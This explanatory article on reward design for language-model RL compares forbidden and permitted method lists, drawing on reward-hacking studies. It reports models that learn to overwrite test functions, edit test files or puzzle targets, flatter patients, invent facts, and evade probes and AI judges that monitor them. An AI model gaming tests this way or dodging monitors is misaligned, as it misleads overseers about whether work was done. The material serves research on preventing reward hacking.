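# Forbidding specific methods versus prescribing permitted methods in reward design

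## Outcomes, methods and the two kinds of rule

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, especially for work with checkable results such as mathematics and programming. Reward design is the choice of what to score. If a designer scores only results, the model can reach them in any way that works, including unacceptable ones. For example, a program can pass its tests by tampering with them instead of solving the problem. The designer can respond by withholding reward from a list of forbidden methods, or by rewarding only methods on a permitted list.

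A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task. For a programming problem, it contains everything the model writes between reading the problem and handing in its code, including any commands it runs. A grader then assigns the result a number called the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm in which the model makes a group of rollouts for the same question. Each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then updates the model to make rollouts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

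Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass and earn 1, while 12 fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that a rollout's value under GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the other rollouts in its group.

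An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final result. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to a pure version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between marked tags, with no conditions on the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition-level mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. DeepSeek chose this design because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. The run did not test prescribed reasoning, but it shows how much learning a designer could lose by adding rules about method.

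A method is the sequence of steps, tools and operations that produces a result. Outcome rewards influence which methods a model uses, even though they score only the result. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by how strongly a training update on one solution would also raise the probability of another. The groups largely matched solution methods that a person would recognise. So rewarding one rollout tends to make others that use the same method more likely.

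This is harmless while the rewarded method is the intended one. Reward hacking is getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding task with such a flaw, in which a response could redefine the function that ran the tests. The grader gave the same 3.0 points for passing whether the code worked or the tests no longer checked anything.

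### What happens to a method nobody listed

A forbidden list rules out named methods and allows all others, while a permitted list allows only named methods or kinds of step. If a designer could write down every possible method, either list could express the same rule, and the choice between them would be a matter of convenience. The lists differ on methods the designer never considered, which a forbidden list allows and a permitted list rejects.

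In computer security, the preference for basing access on permission rather than exclusion goes back to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. The usual argument for it is that people quickly notice when access is wrongly refused but may not notice when it is wrongly granted. This argument is somewhat weaker in training, because a user who cannot open a file complains, whereas a sound method that earns no reward appears less and less often in the model's rollouts, and nobody may learn that it was there.

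### How a rule enters training

Both kinds of list need a detector, which is a program, model or person that judges whether a rollout used a listed method. They also need a way for the detector's judgment to affect what the model learns. At least six such ways exist, and most work with either kind of list.

A **penalty** reduces the reward when the detector finds a forbidden method. Wong and colleagues compared a thresholded penalty, which deducts a fixed amount once the detector's score passes a cut-off, with a progressive penalty, which grows with the score. Whether a penalty deters hacking depends on the reward the model can expect from an honest attempt. In their coding task, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing. With a detector that is right 90% of the time and honest attempts that solve about 35% of problems, they put the expected reward at 0.8 for a hack and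 about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Those figures follow from deducting 3.0 from nine in ten hacks and, by mistake, from one in ten honest attempts. By the same arithmetic, the two expected rewards are equal when the model can solve only 20% of the problems, and below that hacking has the higher expected reward.

A **gate** multiplies the outcome score by 1 if the method meets a condition and by 0 otherwise, so a detected violation earns no more reward than a failure, however good the result.

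**Dropping the rollout** removes it from the update, so training neither rewards the forbidden method nor directly pushes the model away from it. Wong and colleagues call this screening and class it as a weaker signal than either form of penalty.

A **limit on average cost** tolerates violations in single rollouts as long as their average stays within a budget.

**Blocking** happens before any reward is given. The environment refuses an action, such as an edit to read-only test files, and the rollout continues. A working block is very strong evidence about what happened in the training environment, but poor evidence about what the model will do where the block is absent, because the model may never have learned to stop trying.

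**Positive credit for an approved step** rewards a method that the designer wants. DeepSeek did this in a small way for the final R1 model by adding a reward for the share of reasoning written in the target language. It accepted a slight loss of performance in exchange for readable text. Process supervision goes further and grades each step of the work, not only the final answer.

A model may earn this kind of credit without doing the task. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a run that added language credit to the reward for correctness. Incorrect rollouts, which were by then in nearly perfect target language, received between 44% and 82% of all the reward. The common fix is to reverse the gate, so that the model gets credit for method only when its answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) multiplies its behaviour terms by a smooth function that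 is zero for a wrong answer and increases with correctness.

*StructReward* (2026) applies the same idea to steps that match a reference solution. Under its weights, if each component runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer receives at most 0.10, for formatting. A well-formatted correct answer receives 0.35 if its steps match nothing in the reference, and up to about 1.21 if the match is complete.

A correct but unlisted route therefore still earns some reward, and the rule doesn't formally reject any route. But GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If half a group uses approved steps and earns 1.21, while the other half takes a correct but unlisted route and earns 0.35, the average is 0.78, and the update makes the unlisted route less likely, so positive credit for approved steps acts as a soft permitted list.

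### A hundred ways to pass a test suite

Suppose a programming problem has exactly 100 ways to pass its test suite. Seventy are sound because they are different algorithms that solve the problem. Thirty are unsound, such as overwriting the tests or returning memorised answers for the test inputs. The designer does not know all 100. She can forbid the 24 unsound ways she has thought of, or permit only the 40 sound ones she has checked. For now, we assume the detector makes no mistakes.

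| Rule | Sound ways accepted (of 70) | Unsound ways accepted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 70 | 30 |
| Forbidden list of 24 | 70 | 6 |
| Permitted list of 40 | 40 | 0 |

The permitted list accepts no unsound methods, but it rejects 30 sound ones. These may include the fastest algorithm. On a hard problem, they may include the only methods the model is capable of, in which case every rollout in the group earns zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The forbidden list rejects no sound methods, and only 6 of the 76 it accepts (8%) are unsound.

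That 8% is a poor guide to what the trained model will do. All 100 ways pass when carried out properly, but the model won't always carry them out properly. Suppose it succeeds on half of its tries with the sound method it uses most, and on every try with one of the 6 unlisted tricks. Suppose also that a simple update multiplies each method's probability by e^(0.1 × average reward) at every step and then rescales. The odds of the trick against the sound method then grow by about 5% per step. If the trick starts out 10,000 times less likely, it becomes as likely as the sound method after about 184 steps. Making it a hundred times rarer at the start, so that it is a million times less likely, delays this by 92 steps, to about 276.

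Reward can reinforce a method only if the method occurs in a rollout. Long training runs give even rare methods a chance to occur. R1-Zero's run took 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts, so a one-in-a-million method would occur about five times if its probability never changed. Whether that is enough for training to start making the method more common depends on luck and on the size of the updates.

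The calculation also assumed that the trick earns a higher reward. If all 76 accepted ways earn the same reward, the effect predicted by theory is milder. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from an idealised form of training that penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. In the example, the 6 would keep their initial share of accepted rollouts.

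Practical training departs from this ideal because an update on one question changes the model's behaviour on all the others. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13% of rewarded responses were wrong. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with a wide spread between runs. At a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The experiment tested wrong answers rather than methods, but if the result carries over, unlisted tricks that work on every problem, such as overwriting the tests, are more worrying than tricks that work on only one.

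The trained model is unlikely to keep a broad mix of methods. Huang and colleagues prove, under conditions that they say match standard practice, that GRPO and two related algorithms push nearly all the probability for a question onto one strategy while training remains stable. The model's final behaviour on a given problem could therefore be entirely sound or entirely unsound. Forbidding 24 of 30 unsound methods may remove all of the unsound behaviour or none of it, rather than 80%.

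*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, treats this as a general pattern. When the best-scoring option is banned, the new best is often a very similar option that the wording of the ban doesn't cover. According to the essay, the problem arises when something is searching for whatever reaches the goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar options, and the designers lack an exact test of what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the richness condition because no other square plays almost like the centre. Software easily meets it, since an agent forbidden to edit the test file could still edit the script that launches the tests.

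The essay concludes that AI systems should work within a space of approved strategies. In the example, that means giving up the 30 sound methods. The approach also depends on the designer having worded her 40 entries well, because an entry such as "calls a standard library function" would allow many unsound programs.

### What an auditor can claim

A method guarantee is a claim about how accepted results were produced, stated with its error rate, that an auditor can defend. A forbidden list supports the claim that the model used no listed method. In the example, this is true of every accepted rollout even if all of them use one of the 6 unlisted tricks. A permitted list supports the claim that the model used only listed methods, which also excludes tricks nobody has invented yet.

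Sometimes an auditor can defend only a claim about a rate, such as that the model used listed methods in less than 1% of accepted rollouts. This form suits a limit on average cost and an audit by sampling. An auditor who inspects 300 randomly chosen rollouts and finds no violation can put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, because if the rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no violations only about one time in twenty. The figure describes the model that produced those rollouts, and further training can change it.

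These statements all hold only as far as the detector is right, and this can't be established from the training run itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version of this for graders that accept some wrong answers. Training responds only to the grader's verdicts, so the complete record of a run looks the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. No monitor that works from the record alone can tell the two cases apart. The same reasoning applies to a detector of methods. If it accepts a trick as sound, all the rewards and later rollouts will be the same as if the trick were sound, so collecting more logs of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. Measuring the detector's error rate requires information from outside the run, for example from a person who can recognize an overwritten test and checks a sample of accepted programs.

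What the detector looks at also matters. A log of executed commands records the process, but a model's own summary can describe a method the model did not use. Text can mislead a detector even when the detector also sees the code. Wong and colleagues found that an AI judge was more likely to miss a hack when explanatory prose surrounded it. An auditor who has only the summary can vouch only for what the model wrote, which may differ from how it got the result.

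## Penalties for detected test tampering in code training

Code training is convenient for measuring how well a forbidden list works, because researchers can keep a second copy of the tests that the model can't change. They run every program against that copy to learn which programs work, and so how often the detector was right. Wong and colleagues did this for a set of problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming interviews. They had built the first version of the task for the benchmark *Steering RL Training* (2025). Both studies train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and forbid overwriting the function that runs the tests.

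### How the model learns to tamper

The training set has 992 problems of medium and hard difficulty. Before training, the model succeeds in about 20% of its attempts. Each problem ends with a line telling the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its code. If the model's program defines a function with the same name, it replaces the real one. The prompt doesn't mention this possibility. The reward is 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing, so a working program and a broken one with rigged tests both earn 3.5, while an honest program that compiles but fails earns 0.5.

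Both studies used GRPO with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The earlier one ran for 200 steps with three random seeds, which mainly determine the order of the problems. The later one ran for 400 steps with ten seeds. A response counts as a hack if it passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. During evaluation, the researchers gave the test function a random name to rule out that the trained models had only memorised the habit of writing run_tests.

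Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, which was enough for the model to learn to hack. In the earlier benchmark, hacks outnumbered correct answers after roughly 80 to 100 steps in every run without an intervention. The resulting models hacked in 79% of evaluation responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. In the later study, all the unprotected runs on this set of problems ended in hacking.

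### What the interventions changed

In the earlier benchmark, the researchers used their second copy of the tests as a perfect detector and applied a penalty of 3.0 to every hack. Hacking stayed at about 0%. The models also solved more problems than those trained without any loophole, which the researchers did not expect and could not explain.

Dropping the flagged rollouts also looked good at first, with 0.9% hacking and a similar gain in coding. But when Wong and colleagues repeated it for 400 steps with ten seeds, four of the ten runs ended in hacking, even though the detector had removed every hack from the updates. This happened because the definition of a hack covered only programs that overwrote the tests and failed the real ones. A program that overwrote the tests but happened to be correct stayed in the update and earned full reward, so the model still learned to overwrite tests.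 A penalty seems to have discouraged this related behaviour along with the hacks, so dropping needs a more complete list of forbidden behaviours than a penalty does.

The number of seeds matters because a method that fails in 40% of runs will still give three clean runs out of three about 22% of the time. At 95% confidence, three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and ten clean runs with a rate as high as 26%. An auditor making a claim about a particular model therefore has to test that model, because clean results from other runs with the same settings are fairly weak evidence about it.

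Penalties worked less well with an imperfect detector. When the researchers lowered the detector's accuracy from 100% to 90%, hacking emerged in one of three penalised runs, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. Coding performance also declined as the detector became less accurate. GRPO gives each response a single score, so wrongly penalising a program makes all of it less likely, including the good parts, while wrongly dropping it only wastes a rollout. For this reason, dropping harmed coding performance less than penalising with the same faulty detector, though it was also worse at preventing hacking.

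The studies tried two realistic kinds of detector, since a developer would normally have neither a perfect detector nor a corrupted copy of one. One is a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The other is a judge, a second language model that scores the response. In the earlier benchmark, a penalty based on a probe held hacking at 0% in all three runs, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. A conference paper on the same coding environment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant rise in hacking.

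Results were worse in the later study, where most runs hacked despite a simple penalty from either a probe or a judge. Models trained against the judge ended up slightly better at coding than before training, and those trained against the probe slightly worse. Both were far behind models trained without the loophole. Longer runs and more seeds may account for some of the difference from the earlier results, but the probes also differed. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the same hack, while the later one was trained on general examples of deception. On held-out coding responses, the later probe caught only 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of programs that didn't hack. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own coding task, it suppressed hacking well, although they could test it only on a somewhat easier set of problems, some of which overlapped with the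 probe's training data.

Inoculation prompting does not need a detector. During training, the designer adds an instruction that invites or permits the exploit, then removes the instruction afterward. The exploit keeps its full reward. The designer hopes the model learns to exploit only when it has permission, rather than in general. In the earlier benchmark, this gave modest protection, but results varied widely between runs and coding performance fell somewhat. Some versions of the instruction described the loophole explicitly, which a designer can do only if she already knows about it. An auditor can also learn little from the training record, since hacks are expected there, so any claim about the finished model has to come from tests without the instruction.

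### When honest work has the higher expected reward

Why does a 90% accurate penalty sometimes work and sometimes fail? The answer starts from the two expected rewards that Wong and colleagues compare. Their appendix sets the penalty equal to the reward for passing, so a hack comes to:

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

An honest attempt, at the success rate the model has reached when hacking usually breaks out, comes to:

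0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The paper describes the false alarms as falling on 10% of correct attempts. Read literally, that would give about 1.45, so the published figure evidently includes false alarms on failed attempts as well. Honest work has the higher expected reward under either calculation.

The same arithmetic works for any detector accuracy *a*, taken to be equal for hacks and honest programs, and any share *s* of honest attempts that succeed. The advantage of honesty is 3 × (*s* − 2 × (1 − *a*)), so honest work earns more reward on average when the model's success rate is more than twice the detector's error rate.

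| Detector accuracy | Expected reward of a hack | Honest attempt, 20% succeed | Honest attempt, 35% succeed | Honest attempt, 50% succeed | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 100% |

The model starts with a success rate of about 20%, the point at which honest work and tampering have the same expected reward under a 90% accurate detector. Honest work has the higher expected reward only as the model gets better at coding.

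An average success rate also obscures the hard problems. If the model succeeds in 70% of its attempts on half of the problems and in none on the other half, its average is still 35%. An honest attempt then earns an average of 2.3 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, while a hack earns 0.8 on both. GRPO compares rollouts only within the same problem, so training on the second half favours hacking regardless of the results on the first.

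The size of the penalty contributes to this. A deduction of 3.0 leaves a detected hack with a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest failure, so a model that can't solve the problem loses nothing by trying to hack. For an honest failure to score higher than a hack on average, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75 with a 90% accurate detector and 7.5 with a 70% accurate one.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) ran into the same problem. It trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps on a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. At a weight of 1, a hack detected with full certainty gets a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure. Between 30% and 39% of passing solutions were still cheats at the end of training, depending on the detector. At a weight of 0.5, the figures were 53% and 81%. Heavier penalties did suppress the cheating.

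Very large penalties are risky because they also fall on programs that didn't tamper with the tests. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing. The smallest didn't reduce hacking. When the penalty was double the reward and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model returning only incorrect answers, because the penalty had come to outweigh the reward for correct code. Raising the penalty therefore works only if the detector seldom flags legitimate programs.

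Using easier training problems also reduced hacking. The researchers replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49%. With no detector, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier data had not merely delayed hacking.

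The way GRPO scores a group can probably explain this last result. Expected reward alone can't, since an undetected hack earns the maximum on an easy problem too. GRPO gives a hack a much lower relative score when the group already contains honest successes. Suppose one rollout out of 16 is a hack that earns 3.5. If the other 15 compile but fail, the hack's score relative to the group is about +3.9. If eight of the others pass honestly, the hack and each honest solution score about +0.9.

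### Why random errors do less harm

The calculation treats every hack as equally likely to be caught. This holds for the corrupted detectors, because the researchers introduced the detectors' errors at random. Wong and colleagues found that these detectors, at 70% and 90% accuracy, matched or outperformed real ones of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving coding performance. The real judge scored about 86% on labelled examples before training.

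Two detectors that are equally accurate before training can lead to different results. For example, a hack might have ten variants, all equally common at the start. Each attempt earns 0.5 if the detector catches it and 3.5, as much as a perfect solution, if the detector misses it. If a detector makes random errors and catches each variant 90% of the time, every variant has an expected reward of 0.8. A second detector that always catches nine variants and always misses the tenth also catches 90% of hacks at the start, but the nine variants earn 0.5 and the tenth earns 3.5 every time. Training makes the tenth variant more common, so the share of hacks that the second detector catches falls from 90% towards zero.

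Real detectors miss some test tampering, and Wong and colleagues found that models can learn during training to evade detectors that were highly accurate before it began.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore weak support for a guarantee about the methods a trained model uses. Two judges in the study, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, had almost the same accuracy before training, at 85.7% and 85.2%, but models trained under the first solved 12.7% of the test problems afterwards, while those trained under the second solved 19.4%. The researchers recommend choosing a judge by how well it holds up under training. An auditor would also want its error rate on rollouts from late in the run.

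### Countdown-Code

In some tasks, the detector can be almost exact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a task around an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model must combine all of a few given numbers to reach a target. The model gets two files, one for its answer and one containing the tests, and returns edited versions of both. The training reward is 1 if the returned tests pass. A separate true reward, which the model never receives in ordinary training, checks the answer against the original puzzle.

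Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two discovered the exploit. Several models that had not hacked before learned to do so during reinforcement learning after first learning to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a hacking rate of 96%. The researchers had kept every o4-mini solution that passed the tests, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating.

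The researchers then tried to prevent this in the same model by subtracting a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 for each hack. Hacking fell below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving through training. Larger penalties worked better. Penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training set. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest one.

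It is somewhat surprising that these penalties worked. Even the largest left a hack with a reward of 0.25, and an honest failure earns nothing, so hacking should still earn more on any puzzle the model can't solve. The penalties probably worked because this model can solve most of the puzzles. With a penalty of *p* and no false alarms, honest work has the higher expected reward once the success rate exceeds 1 − *p*, which is 25% for the largest penalty and 75% for the smallest. In its best run the model's success rate was about 78%.

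In that best run, the researchers used no penalty. They removed the cheating examples from the imitation data and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward was the highest of any condition. Filtering also needs an exact check only once, on a fixed set of data, while a penalty needs a working detector at every step. But filtering does not prevent exploits that a model finds by itself, as the two models in Countdown-Code did, and as Qwen3-4B did on LeetCode with no cheating examples to imitate.

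Telling the model not to cheat was the worst option. An instruction not to modify the test file reduced hacking faster than the penalties did, but the true reward settled near 40%, and a stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero. Inoculation prompting did better here than on LeetCode. Models cheated almost every time when the prompt gave them permission, and almost never once that instruction was removed. However, the true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered. The instruction described the exact loophole, which may be why the model distinguished the two situations so well.

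The penalty in this experiment relied on the true reward, which a designer doesn't have for most tasks. Khalifa and colleagues point out that it isn't needed here. Every hack in this environment changes something other than the answer, so comparing the returned files with the originals would catch them all. This check amounts to a list of permitted edits with one entry, the line that holds the model's answer. An auditor with both sets of files could run the same check on every rollout.

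### The objection that penalties only chase known exploits

A designer who knows about a loophole can often close it instead of penalizing its use. On LeetCode, loading the real tests after the model's program would have stopped the program from replacing them. Penalties are most useful against exploits the designer doesn't know about, but it is unclear what a detector should look for in that case. Designers who banned functions by name in GPU kernel training faced the same problem.

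The two studies provide some support for this objection. Probes trained on examples of the hack worked much better than the one trained on deception in general. In Countdown-Code, the two models the researchers examined most closely cheated in quite different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained to imitate o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had been trained only with reinforcement learning, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach and never edited the test file. A penalty for editing the tests would have covered almost all of the first model's hacks and none of the second's.

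A forbidden list can name a category of behavior instead of a particular exploit. Wong and colleagues gave their judges a description of the task and a general account of gaming an evaluation, without naming the loophole. They then improved the simple penalty by flagging more responses, replacing hard problems with easier ones, and using a stronger judge. They tested the improved penalty on two tasks other than coding, and in some settings hacking fell to its level before training.

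In the first task, the model answers patients' medical questions and earns half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. The improved judge cut this flattery by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, without reducing correct answers. An improved probe, which dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them, cut flattery nearly as much but lowered performance by 1.2 points. It did so at a setting that flagged answers readily, catching 75% of the hacks in a labelled test but also flagging 48% of the legitimate answers.

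In the second task, the model wrote short biographies under a reward that gave too much weight to detail, which led it to invent facts. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points, while the probe reduced it by only 9. Even with the judge, 32% of claims proved accurate, compared with 23% before training and 49% for models trained on a balanced reward. The penalty therefore stopped the wholesale invention of facts but achieved only part of the accuracy gain that came from the balanced reward.

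These judges also relied on somewhat more knowledge of the exploits than the reply assumes. The medical judge's prompt included the fact that the scoring gave some credit for matching the patient's framing, which comes close to naming the loophole. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for flagging a response using labelled examples from the same tasks, including some written by models that had already learned to hack. A designer facing an unknown exploit would have no such examples.

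## Limits on average harm in constrained reinforcement learning

A designer who uses a fixed penalty must choose its size before training. In constrained reinforcement learning, she instead chooses how often she will tolerate a violation, and an algorithm looks for the penalty that produces that rate. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets the chosen collision rate.

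The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost function, separate from the reward, and a limit *d* on the expected cost. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trained model is one example. If J_r(π) is the policy's expected total reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the problem is:

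maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ *d*

Suppose a rollout is assigned a cost of 1 if it uses a forbidden method and 0 otherwise. J_c is then the share of rollouts that use a forbidden method, and *d* is the largest share the designer tolerates. The constraint still relies on a list of forbidden methods, because using a method that isn't on the list adds no cost.

### How the multiplier finds the penalty

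The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one formula, using a number λ, called the multiplier, that can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − *d*)

Training alternates between two steps.

1. The algorithm holds λ fixed and updates the model to increase L. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per unit of cost, since λ × *d* is the same for every policy.
2. The algorithm measures the average cost of recent rollouts and adds α × (J_c − *d*) to λ, where α is a step size. The multiplier therefore rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model stays under it, stopping at zero.

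*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this to GRPO. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation from its derivation because that division stops the update from following the gradient of L.

For example, suppose a forbidden method may be used in at most 10% of episodes. Policy A earns 10 and uses one in 30% of episodes, while policy B earns 6 and never uses one. Running A in a third of episodes and B in the rest brings the rate to 10% and earns (10 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 7.33. A larger share of A would break the limit, and a smaller share would earn less.

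With a penalty of λ per violation, A is worth 10 − 0.3λ and B is still worth 6, so the two tie at λ of about 13.3. Below that, A is the best policy, with violations in 30% of episodes, and above it, B is the best, with none. At the tie, every mixture of A and B is equally good, so no fixed penalty makes the mixture the designer wants the only best policy.

An adjustable multiplier reaches the right mixture by switching between A and B. If λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the model always switches at once to the better policy, each update with A adds 0.2 to λ and each update with B subtracts 0.1. The first 67 updates all use A and raise λ to 13.4. After that, training repeats a cycle of one update with A and two with B, which gives the right mixture.

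The early updates break the limit, and the mixture exists only as an average over the training run. If the developer stops and keeps the latest model, she gets either A or B. Real models change gradually and can mix methods within a single policy, so the swings needn't be this extreme. Still, a result about the average over training may not hold for the released model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a modified update designed to make the final policy approach the solution.

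### What a 10% limit tells an auditor

The constraint in the example allows the forbidden method in one episode in ten, and the best mixture uses the whole allowance because violations earn extra reward. Raising the limit from 10% to 11% would add about 0.13 to the best achievable reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* derives the same result for agents with spending budgets, showing that they overspend at the allowed rate once the multiplier, if it has no upper cap, has settled at a positive value. A model stays below its limit only if further violations would earn no more reward.

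If training succeeds, an auditor can claim that the detector finds a listed method in at most 10% of rollouts on tasks like those in training. Over a million rollouts, that allows 100,000 violations, which could be spread evenly across tasks or make up every rollout on one task in ten. Optimisation tends to concentrate them where a violation adds the most reward, probably on tasks the model can't do honestly. A user who brings only such tasks might see a listed method every time.

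Detector errors change what the limit means. If a detector misses half of all violations and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 20%. If a detector instead flags 10% of honest rollouts, a completely honest model has a measured rate of 10%. The model could not meet a limit of 5% by working honestly, so the multiplier would keep rising and push it towards whatever the detector flags least.

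If the limit were set to zero, with costs of 0 and 1, the multiplier could never fall, so the method would become an automatic search for a large enough penalty. In the example, the search would stop soon after the multiplier passed 13.3, but with any false alarms it might never stop.

### Fixed penalties against adjustable ones

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm of the same name (CPO) and compared it with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on simulated robots. In a task called Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies that collected reward but incurred massive constraint costs, while a penalty of 5 kept the agent from learning to earn any reward. A designer would have had to find a workable value between 1 and 5 by trial and error.

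Fixed penalties are also difficult to set for a mathematical reason. A designer might make the penalty grow smoothly as a policy exceeds its limit, for instance with the square of the excess. *CSPO* (2026) notes that such penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity. Large coefficients, however, make training noisier and can make the policy overly cautious.

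Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two arguments against fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. First, a designer can't tell which penalty will produce the desired level of safety without training the agent. Second, a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training. The researchers cite earlier experiments for both points. Their own benchmark compares constrained methods only with agents trained without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done as well.

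The benchmark has 18 constrained tasks, in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. The researchers ran two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a multiplier. The table gives results relative to plain PPO, averaged over all 18 tasks with three random seeds each.

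| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed about 97% of the excess cost but also lost 70% to 76% of the reward. CPO kept much more reward but failed to meet the limit on almost every task, which contradicted the 2017 results. Some reward must be lost to avoid hazards, but part of the loss looks like a failure to learn. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned almost no reward, although plain PPO had learned to walk there. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the figures may not show the best each can do.

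### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a more detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful.

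The researchers therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses once for each quality. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when a single ranking covered both.

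A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that its score is positive for a harmful response and negative for a safe one. The 14 categories work as a list of forbidden content in answers, so an auditor would learn little from even a perfect result about how the model arrived at an answer.

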